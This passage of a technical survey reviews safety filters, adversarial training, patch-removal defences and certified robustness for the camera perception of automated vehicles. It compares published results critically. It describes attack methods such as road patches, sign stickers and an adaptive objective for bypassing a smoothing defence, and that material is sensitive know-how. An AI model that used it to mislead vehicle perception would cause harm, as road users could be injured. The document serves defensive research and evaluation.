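The third simulation compared GUARDIAN with the three barrier-based filters from the theory above: the measurement-robust filter of Dean and colleagues, the robust filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues, and the version by Daş and colleagues that adjusts its margin. The system had a single state, which had to stay between about −1 and 1, and a sensor that was much less reliable near the lower limit. Under the sensor's formula, a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but 0.02 near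 the upper one.

| Filter | Measurement error 0.1 | Measurement error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, cautious mainly near the lower limit | Safe |
| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious | Optimisation found no solution |
| Robust | Safe, equally cautious at both limits | Protected only an enlarged set |
| Adjusted margin | Crossed the lower limit | Protected only an enlarged set |

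The failures at the larger error are consistent with the limits in the barrier filters' own theorems, so poor tuning alone does not explain them. But Rober and colleagues chose a sensor that favours a filter whose margin depends on the state, and they acknowledge that the other methods were not designed for attacks. The disturbance was a constant error, and the system had no camera or trained network.

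### Where the guarantee stops

GUARDIAN's proof requires that a single direction of control is safe for every possible state near or beyond the boundary. Designers can check in advance whether such a direction exists near each part of the boundary. The current set of possible states depends on the image, so its size has to be checked while the vehicle is moving. If the set is too large, the filter can still apply the command with the best worst-case score, but the proof no longer applies.

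The filter can fail under the 1.2-metre attack on the lane model. Suppose the calculated set extends 1.2 metres to each side of the shifted estimate. When the car is actually in the centre of the lane, the set runs from 2.4 metres left of the centre to the centre itself. It crosses only the left line, so the filter steers right. As the car nears the right line, the set reaches both lines and the guarantee no longer holds. The filter keeps steering right because more of the set still lies beyond the left line. The car ends up 0.3 metres over the right line, as it did with the relaxed barrier filter.

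With GUARDIAN, two edges can therefore still conflict, but only when a particular set reaches both. This is an advantage over the measurement-robust filter for the lane, which has no solution at any position once $E$ exceeds 0.9 metres. An adaptive attack could look for images that make the set as wide as possible, but Rober and colleagues did not test this.

The theorem also covers only systems with one control input, such as steering. The landmark vehicle had two inputs, but its motion separated into two independent parts with one input each. The motion of a car that can avoid an obstacle by braking, swerving or both may not separate this way.

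Calculating $V$ is another obstacle because the usual method stores it on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per state variable, the aircraft's three variables require a million points, and a vehicle with six would require a trillion. A faster onboard computer would not help, because this calculation happens before the vehicle moves. Rober and colleagues suggest using learned approximations instead.

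### Filters that allow for attacked sensors

Another approach assumes a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls, rather than on how far each reading can change. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker send any value through up to $s$ sensors. The software leaves out each possible group of $s$ sensors in turn and calculates which states are consistent with the other sensors' recent readings. The filter then permits only commands that are safe for all of these states.

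If removing any $2s$ sensors still leaves enough to determine the state, the only plausible state is the true one. If this holds for any $s$ sensors but not any $2s$, there may be several plausible states, but always a finite number.

In the lane model, suppose the car has two independent position sensors and an attack shifts one sensor's reading 1.2 metres to the left. Both positions are plausible, so a centred car must move right at between 0.3 and 0.9 metres a second. The unshifted sensor still sets the upper limit, which falls to zero at the right line, so the car moves off centre but stays in its lane. The same attack put a car with only one sensor over the line. The two limits conflict only if the readings differ by more than 1.8 metres.

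This protection depends on the sensors failing separately, which two cameras facing the same patch may not do.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, added an allowance for ordinary sensor noise and tested the method on a physical drone that had to stay within a permitted area. The drone had two copies of each horizontal position and velocity reading. Under attack, it behaved safely only with the filter. The guarantee assumes that some command always satisfies every condition, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify. When no such command existed, their software ordered the drone to stop moving. This is reasonable for a drone that can hover, but a car on a motorway can't stop at once and may not be safe once stopped.

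A filter can also exploit the physical limits of an attack. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks on lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The attack equipment it considered can insert false points only within a sector of about 8°. The protective software compares each scan with a map and discards a sector that does not match. In simulation, a drone with this protection avoided obstacles, while one with a baseline controller crashed. The method needs an accurate map, so it would be less useful around moving obstacles.

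### Noise tests on humanoid robots

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) tested several filters on a simulated humanoid robot by adding random noise or a delay to the obstacle distances the filters used. They did not optimise these errors to cause harm, although the title calls the testing adversarial. Noise sharply increased collisions for a filter that pushes the robot away from obstacles with simulated repulsive forces, while a barrier filter remained fairly stable. With delayed distances, however, the repulsive filter had the fewest collisions.

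Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary. They studied one benchmark task with few random seeds, and some filters failed even with accurate distances. With 30 obstacles and no added error, the barrier filter spent 106 time steps in collision and the repulsive filter spent 646. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that ordinary task requests can also lead humanoids with safety filters into collisions without any perception error, both in simulation and on a physical robot. An experiment on perception attacks therefore needs a control run with correct inputs.

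### A printed patch on a physical vehicle

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a printed patch against a camera-fed barrier filter on a physical vehicle. Tan and colleagues' drone was physical and had a barrier filter, but the attack changed position and velocity readings, not camera images. The taxiing aircraft relied on a camera network, but it was simulated and the attack changed the images digitally.

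GUARDIAN's result does not predict the outcome of a test with a printed patch, because no pixel budget limits such a patch. The true state could then lie outside the calculated set of states. The patch would also fill more of the image as the vehicle approached, so the error might grow as the vehicle had less room to correct. The test would need a separate measurement of the vehicle's position, since the filter's log could show the vehicle as safe throughout even if it was not.

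## Adversarial training and other defences tested by experiment

GUARDIAN limits what the vehicle does when an attacker misleads the vision network. Other defences try to prevent the error by retraining the network, cleaning the image before the network receives it, or detecting signs of an attack. Some of them cut the average error sharply, but the tests do not establish the largest error an attacker could still cause, which a safety filter needs. Most of the driving defences have also been tested only against attacks that were not designed to get around them.

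### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower its loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within the pixel budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Each step of adversarial training first attacks every image in a small batch, usually with projected gradient descent, while the network's weights stay fixed. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked images. The next step creates new attacks against the updated weights, so the network can't memorise one set of perturbations. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

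The four-pixel distance model shows the effect on the weights. Suppose the true distance is 0.06 metres, the model outputs 0.10 metres, and the attack, with a budget of 0.02, raises that output to 0.12 metres. With a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.5, each weight falls by 0.5 × output error × pixel value.

| Pixel | Attacked value | Weight before | After an ordinary step | After an adversarial step |
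|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | +0.4000 | +0.3900 | +0.3844 |
| 2 | 0.48 | −0.3000 | −0.3100 | −0.3144 |
| 3 | 0.52 | +0.2000 | +0.1900 | +0.1844 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.1000 | −0.1100 | −0.1144 |
| Sum of sizes | | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9976 |

An attacker can shift the output by at most the budget times the sum in the last row. The ordinary step leaves this sum unchanged, and the adversarial step reduces it slightly. Thousands of adversarial steps can make a network much less sensitive, but they can also make it less accurate on clean images, because the network has to be sensitive to faint details to get some of them right.

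### Accuracy on standard photographs

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) of all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024, with that of undefended networks. The table gives the most robust network for each dataset. The last column is an average over the robust networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an undefended network with exactly the same architecture.

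| Dataset | Pixel budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also gives a larger average loss for CIFAR-100 of 17.5 points, which includes approximate matches between architectures, but this figure is probably too high. For the top CIFAR-100 network, the calculation subtracts from 95.34%, the accuracy the paper gives for the substitute architecture on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset.

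Defences have improved. On RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020, an undefended network had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44%. But a budget of 8/255, about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, is small, and the attack still fools today's best network on about one in five of the images it would otherwise label correctly. Larger budgets do much more damage. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack, and its robust accuracy fell from 47% at the smallest of four budgets to 11% at the largest. On CIFAR-100, at the largest budget, ten-step training gave 4% and a faster method based on a one-step attack gave 0%.

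### Distances and stop signs

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector and the openpilot network that estimates the distance to the car ahead.

For the distance test, they altered the pixels showing the car ahead in recorded videos and compared the network's distance estimates with those it made on clean frames. They used four methods: random noise, the fast gradient sign method, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack. Auto-PGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack updates a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame. The table shows the average error before and after training on a mixture of all four. A positive error means the network overestimated the distance.

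| Attack | Car 0–20 m ahead: before → after | Car 60–80 m ahead: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 → 0.25 m | 0.14 → −43.04 m |
| Fast gradient sign method | 18.34 → 4.17 m | 4.65 → 0.16 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 → 5.84 m | 8.49 → 1.47 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 → 4.89 m | 6.83 → 0.79 m |

The improvement at close range is large, but an average error of 5.84 metres is still dangerous when the car ahead is at most 20 metres away. If the −43-metre figure is right, random noise made the retrained network place distant cars 43 metres too close. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a cost of training for robustness at close range. I would be cautious about the figure, because the same network's average error at that distance was below 1.5 metres under each of the three stronger attacks. It may be a misprint or the result of a fault in one test.

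The other results probably make the training look more effective than it is, because the team apparently generated the attacked images once, trained on some of them and tested on others. Full adversarial training generates new attacks against the current weights at every step, and a proper test would generate new attacks against the retrained network.

The network's training data made a large difference for stop signs. The table gives average precision, and the stickers come from Eykholt and colleagues' method.

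| Images used for retraining | Tested on the fast gradient sign method | Tested on stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 89.0% |
| Random noise | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | Not reported | 87.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Stickers | 40.8% | Not reported |
| Mixture | 88.6% | 82.0% |

The detector retrained on stickers did much worse against the fast gradient sign method than the original detector. None of the retrained detectors beat the original on stickers by this measure, although they found slightly more of the signs. However, these attacks were not strong tests. Random noise lowered the original detector's precision to 70%, whereas Auto-PGD left it at 95%, so the team had probably not optimised Auto-PGD well for this detector.

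There is less evidence on lane networks and driving policies. Sato and colleagues left adversarial training of lane networks to future work. The closest evidence on driving policies comes from Liu and colleagues' simulated robots, which did not use camera images. Those robots became safer but earned less reward.

### Why small-change training may not stop a patch

A linear model shows why robustness to faint changes need not carry over to patches. In the earlier model, which has 10,000 pixels and an average weight size of 0.002, changing every pixel by 0.02 shifts the output by 0.4 metres. A patch over 400 mid-grey pixels, 4% of the image, can change each of them by 0.5, which shifts the output by the same amount.

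Suppose adversarial training halves the sum of the weight sizes. The full-image attack then shifts the output by 0.2 metres, whichever weights have shrunk. If every weight has halved, the patch also shifts the output by 0.2 metres, but if the remaining weight is concentrated in the patch's 400 pixels, the patch can shift it by 5 metres. A test with small changes would give the same result for both sets of weights, although this is an extreme case and a real network isn't linear.

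### Cleaning the image first

Some defences process the image before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. Sato and colleagues tried five such methods against their road patch: JPEG compression, coarser pixel values, added random noise, median blurring, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and then rebuilds the image). They varied each method's strength and measured both how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane without an attack.

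Every method could reduce the attack's success rate at a high enough strength, but it then also made normal driving worse. At settings where the car still stayed in its lane in all the normal scenarios, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. Sato and colleagues suggest that these methods mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to see, whereas the road patch uses visible marks. Blurring the image enough to remove broad stains from the road would probably obscure the lane lines too.

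Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Median blurring raised the stop-sign detector's precision from 73% to 85% under the fast gradient sign method but only from 89.0% to 89.5% with stickers. Randomly resizing and padding the image reduced the close-range error in distance estimates under Auto-PGD from 34 metres to 5. At 60 to 80 metres, however, it turned an 8-metre overestimate into a 21-metre underestimate. It caused almost the same underestimate when the only disturbance was random noise, so this defence could make a car brake for distant traffic when nobody is attacking it.

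They also tried repairing images with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in repeated steps. It reduced the close-range error to 5 metres and improved stop-sign detection, including on signs with stickers. But each image took one to two seconds to repair, during which a car at 45 mph travels 20 to 40 metres.

### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences locate the patch, cover or smooth it, and run the detector on the resulting image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 patch defences, mostly of this kind, on 94,000 images of people with patches meant to hide them. The 94 types of patch were computed against 11 detectors with full access to their weights.

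Without a defence, the patches reduced average precision to 31%, averaged over the detectors. The best defence, NutNet, uses a generative network to separate patches from normal image content. It raised average precision to 77% and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD, which looks for regions that do not fit the rest of the scene, reached 76% but took about 30 seconds per image. Accuracy in locating patches was a poor predictor of protection. NAPGuard located them best, but more attacks succeeded against it than against NutNet.

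These defences can also fail on patterns unlike their training examples. With SAC, a network trained to outline patches, the detector's precision was 4% for patterns from one cloak-based attack. Training SAC on many more kinds of patch, though not on those patterns, raised precision to 71%. Patches that look like natural pictures were also hard to remove, and most defences improved precision against them by only a few points. This mattered less because precision under these patches was already above 70% without any defence.

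Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well here too, except for PAD, which often mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. For a safety filter, this has the same effect as an attacker hiding the pedestrian.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

A real object behaves consistently, so a system can check whether its label, motion and position fit together. *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against driving systems, cites "That Person Moves Like a Car", a method that looks for wrong labels by their inconsistency over space and time. This check suits wrong labels better than missing objects, which have no label or motion to compare. An attacker can also design an attack to be consistent, as Ju and colleagues did with their vehicle camouflage.

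Nguyen and colleagues propose monitoring steering, processing load and frame rate together, because their attacks affected each differently. But projected gradient descent slowed the software only because the attack ran on the car's own computer. A printed patch adds no computation, so the monitor could detect one only from the steering, and a sharp bend can also produce large steering angles.

Comparing the camera with a separate source is more promising. Sato and colleagues discuss two options without testing them. Lidar can detect painted lines because they reflect laser light differently from asphalt, but when they wrote, a unit for automated driving cost at least $4,000. A detailed map could supply the lane's true position, but someone has to keep it accurate, and the car has to know where it is on the map. Errors in satellite positioning or ordinary lane detection can make the map and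 camera disagree when there is no attack, so an alarm has to tolerate some disagreement, which an attacker can exploit.

### Steering by uncertainty

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed how openpilot drives once its perception becomes unreliable. They had noticed that the lane network's confidence fell sharply as the car approached the dirty road patch. Their system uses a low confidence score as its alarm and then does four things:

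1. It selects the most confident lane detection from the last seven frames, about 0.35 seconds.
2. It estimates the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines. One part, $\sigma_{\text{data}}$, is a direct output of the network. The other, $\sigma_{\text{model}}$, measures how much 20 predictions differ when the software randomly switches off parts of the network. The total is $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\sigma_{\text{model}}^2$.
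3. It moves both lines inwards by $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ and plans a path between them, giving more weight to the less uncertain line.
4. It brakes.

The modified version of openpilot reportedly reduced the car's largest sideways deviation by 55% to 90%, compared with the unmodified software under the same attack. The tests used a closed-loop simulator at about 45 mph, with patches at three distances and with different shares of their pixels altered. The car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres with the original software and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified version.

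By Sato and colleagues' thresholds, a car that deviates by 0.4 metres stays in its lane on a highway but not on a local road. In a separate test on recorded highway images, the deviation fell by 66.8% from more than 1.5 metres. Braking could not have contributed to that reduction because the recording fixed the car's speed. In the simulator, slower driving may explain some of the benefit, because a slower car drifts less for the same steering error.

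The defence relies on the patch lowering the network's confidence, which Sato and colleagues had no reason to prevent when they designed their patch. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a term to the objective that rewards high confidence. If the new patch still bent the detected lane lines, it would not set off the alarm. The extra term might also weaken the patch, but Jiao and colleagues do not report testing such an attack.

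### How an adaptive attack defeats a defence

LGS, a simple patch defence from 2019, smooths regions of an image where neighbouring pixels differ greatly, on the assumption that they differ more in a patch than in an ordinary scene. In the main comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it raised average precision from 31% to 72%.

An attacker who knows this can change the objective. If $L_{\text{hide}}$ measures how confidently the detector still finds the person, the adaptive attack solves

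$$\min_\delta\ L_{\text{hide}}(\delta)+\mu\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}|\delta_i-\delta_j| .$$

The second term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a larger $\mu$ makes the patch smoother. The optimiser searches for the most effective smooth patch, so LGS has no large differences to remove. Zheng and colleagues found that adding patch smoothness to the objective made LGS easier to bypass, and an adaptive attack also defeated SAC easily. The earlier score was correct for the patches they had used, but it gave little indication of what a prepared attacker could do.

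PAD resisted adaptive attacks well, and DIFFender, which repairs images with a diffusion model, resisted them better than NutNet did. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make it hard to compute the gradients that an adaptive attack needs. I find this only moderately reassuring, because an attacker can average over random choices, as expectation over transformation does, or replace an awkward step with a simpler one, as Sato and colleagues did with openpilot's controller. Jedi and Zmask resisted for a better reason. They look for properties that make a patch effective, so a patch without those properties also does less harm. But they raised precision only to 59% and 57% in the main comparison.

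A stronger standard attack can expose some weak defences without being adaptive. ClusTR, a training method from 2020, scored 0.00% on RobustBench's early leaderboard, the same as an undefended network. Adaptive tests take a long time and nobody can standardise them, so RobustBench uses one fixed set of attacks. A good score there therefore does not replace an adaptive test.

| Defence | Attack used in the test | Attack designed against the defence? |
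|---|---|---|
| Retraining for distances and stop signs (Chen and colleagues) | Attack images apparently generated in advance | Apparently not |
| Image processing for lane detection (Sato and colleagues) | Road patch | Hardly matters, since every method failed at usable settings |
| Uncertainty-based steering (Jiao and colleagues) | Road patch | None reported |
| Patch removal for person detection (Zheng and colleagues) | 94 types of patch | Yes; SAC and LGS failed, PAD largely held |

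### Why average robustness gives no error bound

A safety filter designed for a state-error bound $E$ needs every possible error to be no larger than $E$. Experiments measure something else. If $e_i$ is the size of the error that an attack caused in test frame $i$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\ \le\ \max_i e_i\ \le\ \text{largest error any permitted attack can cause}\ \le\ E .$$

Adversarial training may lower the average error, but this puts no useful limit on the worst error an attacker could cause. An average error of 0.1 metres over 1,000 frames could mean 999 perfect estimates and one that is wrong by 100 metres. The attacker can also choose the place and time, so rare failures matter more than their share of the test suggests. Even the largest error in the test shows only how much damage the tested attacks could do.

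The averages in the distance tests are even less useful to a filter's designer, because positive and negative errors cancel. A network that places one car 10 metres too far away and another 10 metres too close has an average error of zero. Robust accuracy on photographs does not measure distance. Jiao and colleagues estimate uncertainty in metres, but a range of one standard deviation would still miss the true line about a third of the time if the errors followed a normal distribution, which is how they model part of the uncertainty.

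Suppose a designer of the lane filter retrains the network, finds no attack that shifts the estimate by more than 0.4 metres, and sets $E=0.4$. If a new attack shifts the estimate 0.6 metres to the left, the filter lets the car move right until it is 0.2 metres over the line. The centring controller would stop sooner, at 0.6 metres from the centre, but the filter wouldn't prevent a driver or a faulty planner from pushing the car further.

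Comparing the camera's estimate with an independent sensor could bound the error under stronger assumptions. Suppose a map-based position is always within 0.3 metres of the true position, and the system rejects any camera estimate more than 0.5 metres from the map-based one. Every accepted estimate is then within 0.8 metres of the true position, just inside the lane filter's 0.9-metre limit, however badly the attack has misled the camera. The designer has to justify the 0.3 metres separately, make sure that the attacker can't corrupt the map or the positioning system, and decide what the car should do when it rejects the camera's estimate.

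## Certified perception: what has been proved and for which attacks

A certified bound limits how far a network's output can move under every change in a stated class, including changes no attacker has tried. A safety filter designed for a state-error bound $E$ needs such a limit. Researchers have proved bounds of this kind for faint changes across the whole image, and have proved that some classifiers keep the right label when a patch of limited size covers part of the image. For lane centring, a bound in metres on the error that a printed road patch can cause would be more useful, but it is much harder to obtain.

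### Carrying an interval through a network

Bound propagation starts from the range of values that each pixel could have and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The following tiny network estimates the distance $d$ in metres to a lane line from two pixels, using two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,10x_1+10x_2-9),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,10x_1-10x_2),\qquad d=h_1-h_2 .$$

With both pixels at 0.50, the estimate is 1 metre. An attacker with a pixel budget of 0.02 can move each pixel to any value between 0.48 and 0.52.

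1. The sum inside the first neuron then lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and the sum inside the second between −0.4 and 0.4.
2. Replacing negative values with zero leaves the first range unchanged and turns the second into 0 to 0.4.
3. The output is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 metres and at most 1.4 − 0 = 1.4 metres.

The true range is 0.6 to 1.4 metres. The interval method gives a wider range because it combines the lowest value of $h_1$ with the highest value of $h_2$, although no single image produces both.

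CROWN, a method that many verification tools use, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. It encloses each bend in the network between two straight lines. For sums between −0.4 and 0.4, the second neuron's output never exceeds half the sum plus 0.2, which gives

$$d\ \ge\ (10x_1+10x_2-9)-\big(5x_1-5x_2+0.2\big)=5x_1+15x_2-9.2\ \ge\ 0.4 .$$

The upper limit stays at 1.4 metres. The largest drop that the method cannot rule out has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6 metres, while the attacker can achieve at most 0.4. GUARDIAN calculates such bounds for each frame. According to Rober and colleagues, CROWN's running time grows polynomially with the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

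Patches make the bounds much looser. If the attacker can set $x_1$ to anything between 0 and 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0.50, the true output remains between 0 and 1 metre. The interval method gives −5 to 6 metres, and even the best choice of straight lines gives −2 to 3 metres, which is still too wide for a filter to use.

Certified training reduces the slack by training the network to keep the calculated bound small, whereas adversarial training only lowers the loss on the attacks it finds. The first certified defence against patches used certified training, with bounds calculated from plain intervals. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, it certified 51.9% of images against a patch covering 0.4% of the picture and 30.8% against one covering 2.4%, according to the comparison in *PatchCleanser*. Its accuracy on clean images was only 65.8% and 47.8%, respectively. The training also required too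 much computation for large photographs.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method that guarantees robustness without analysing the inside of the network. The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original network.

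Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ can lower $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $r$ and raise $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most $r$. The winner therefore keeps its lead for every perturbation shorter than

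$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, this gives $R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16$.

The Euclidean length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The certificate covers changing one colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1, which has length 1, but not changing two channels by that much, which has length 1.41. Turning a black pixel white changes all three channels and has length 1.73, so the certificate does not cover even a one-pixel patch.

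A patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph contains 1,024 pixels. If they start mid-grey and the attacker makes every channel black or white, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 27.7, which is 24 times the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 27.7 with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 12, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that much noise would completely obscure the picture.

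The certificate is meant for a different attack, one that spreads the change over the whole photograph. If the attacker spreads it evenly, a length of 1.16 allows a change of about 0.003 per channel value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A large certified radius in a paper's results may therefore describe changes that nobody could print and that a camera might not record.

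### Two rounds of masking

A certificate against patches must hold for any change within a small area of the image. PatchGuard, from 2021, achieved this with a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The drawback is that no feature draws on the whole object. On ImageNet, PatchGuard labelled 54.6% of clean images correctly and certified 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

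*PatchCleanser* works with any classifier because it changes only the image. It hides square areas one at a time, with masks placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the patch is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to cover every possible patch position.

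In the first round, the software applies each mask separately and classifies each masked image. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every mask in the set in turn. If the minority label stays the same under every second mask, the software returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

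For example, suppose an attacker has put a patch on a stop sign, and only one of four masks, B, covers the patch.

| First mask | Label | Labels with second mask A, B, C, D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yield | Yield, stop, yield, yield | Reject |
| B | Stop | Stop, stop, stop, stop | Return "stop" |
| C | Limit 80 | Not needed | Majority label |
| D | Limit 80 | Not needed | Majority label |

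To certify the sign, the designers take a clean picture of it and check that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If all 666 labels are right, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer:

1. A wrong label cannot win the first round unanimously. The mask that covers the patch leaves the same image as it would without an attack, so it produces the right label.
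2. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round. One of the second masks covers the patch, and the result is again a clean image with two masks, which has the right label.
3. A wrong majority label cannot win by default. The right label is then in the minority, and the mask that covers the patch carries it through the second round.

Agreement among the masked versions of an attacked picture would prove nothing without the earlier check on the clean one.

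The table gives the results for *PatchCleanser*'s best classifier on ImageNet. Without the defence, the same type of network labels 84.8% of clean images correctly.

| Patch, share of the image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | Above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | Above 80% | 20.5% |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is slow. It took 672 milliseconds to process one image, during which a car at 45 mph travels 13.5 metres. With fewer, larger masks, it took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Several processors could share the work, since the masked images within a round do not depend on one another. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the masks to the network's internal features instead of the input image.

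### Traffic signs and a faster method

ImageNet results do not carry over to road signs, because a mask can hide the only part of the sign that matters. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same defence to German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. It certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images for two ordinarily trained classifiers. The smaller classifier misclassified about 3% of images when a single mask was near the edge, but 50% to 59% when the mask covered the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit images was certified.

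The team then trained the classifiers on images covered with random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. The certification procedure stayed the same, so the proof still applies. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the larger ResNet-50. With the defence running, ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The network may have learned to rely on fragments of digits or on cues around them, because training cannot recover digits that a mask hides completely.

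Under digital patches, the defended ResNet-50 labelled 85.7% of signs correctly. The patches targeted the network without its defence, so a better attack could lower that figure. Unlike an ordinary test, the certificate guarantees at least 60.0% accuracy on the same images against any single patch of the assumed size. Both figures come from 2,000 test images, with each network trained once.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for ImageNet, with 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. It uses one round of masks that covers every possible patch position six times. If the predicted labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label.

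The printed proofs show that enough masks cover the patch, but not that this rule then selects the right label. If the six covering masks produce "stop" and the attacker makes exactly six other masked images produce "yield", both labels meet the condition. The 75.5% lower limit remains unproved until a proof addresses this case.

The saving in time is also doubtful. By Lyu and colleagues' own formula, sixfold coverage with 48-pixel masks needs 1,176 masked images, compared with at most 666 for *PatchCleanser*, although they stress that the computation grows with the number of masks and not with its square.

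### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

*PatchCleanser*'s check needs a clean picture and the right label, and a car on the road has neither. The defence may return the right label for an attacked sign, but the software has no way to determine whether the proof covers that sign. Running the check on the received picture, with the network's label in place of the right one, does not help. If the patch has made the network mislabel the sign, the mask that covers the patch restores the right label, so the labels disagree and the check fails.

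Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved this limit and found a way around it. Their software searches for one mask after which the label stays the same whichever three further masks are added. If it finds one, even a second patch could not change the label, and the software can certify the picture it has received. The certificate shows that the network would give the clean picture the same label, though that label may be wrong.

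MRCert and PatchCURE were tested on 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with patches covering 2% of the image. MRCert labeled 49.0% of them correctly and certified about half of those, or 24.8% of the total. PatchCURE labeled 62.2% correctly but could certify none. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to check the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for driving.

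A weaker guarantee is to detect the attack without recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this guarantee to images that the network labels inconsistently under different masks. The *PatchCleanser* paper compares its method with Minority Reports, an earlier detection method that certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker can make a detection system raise an alarm in every frame. This may be acceptable if the car can hand over to a driver or stop safely, but it also lets the attacker stop the car.

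### Certificates for detected objects

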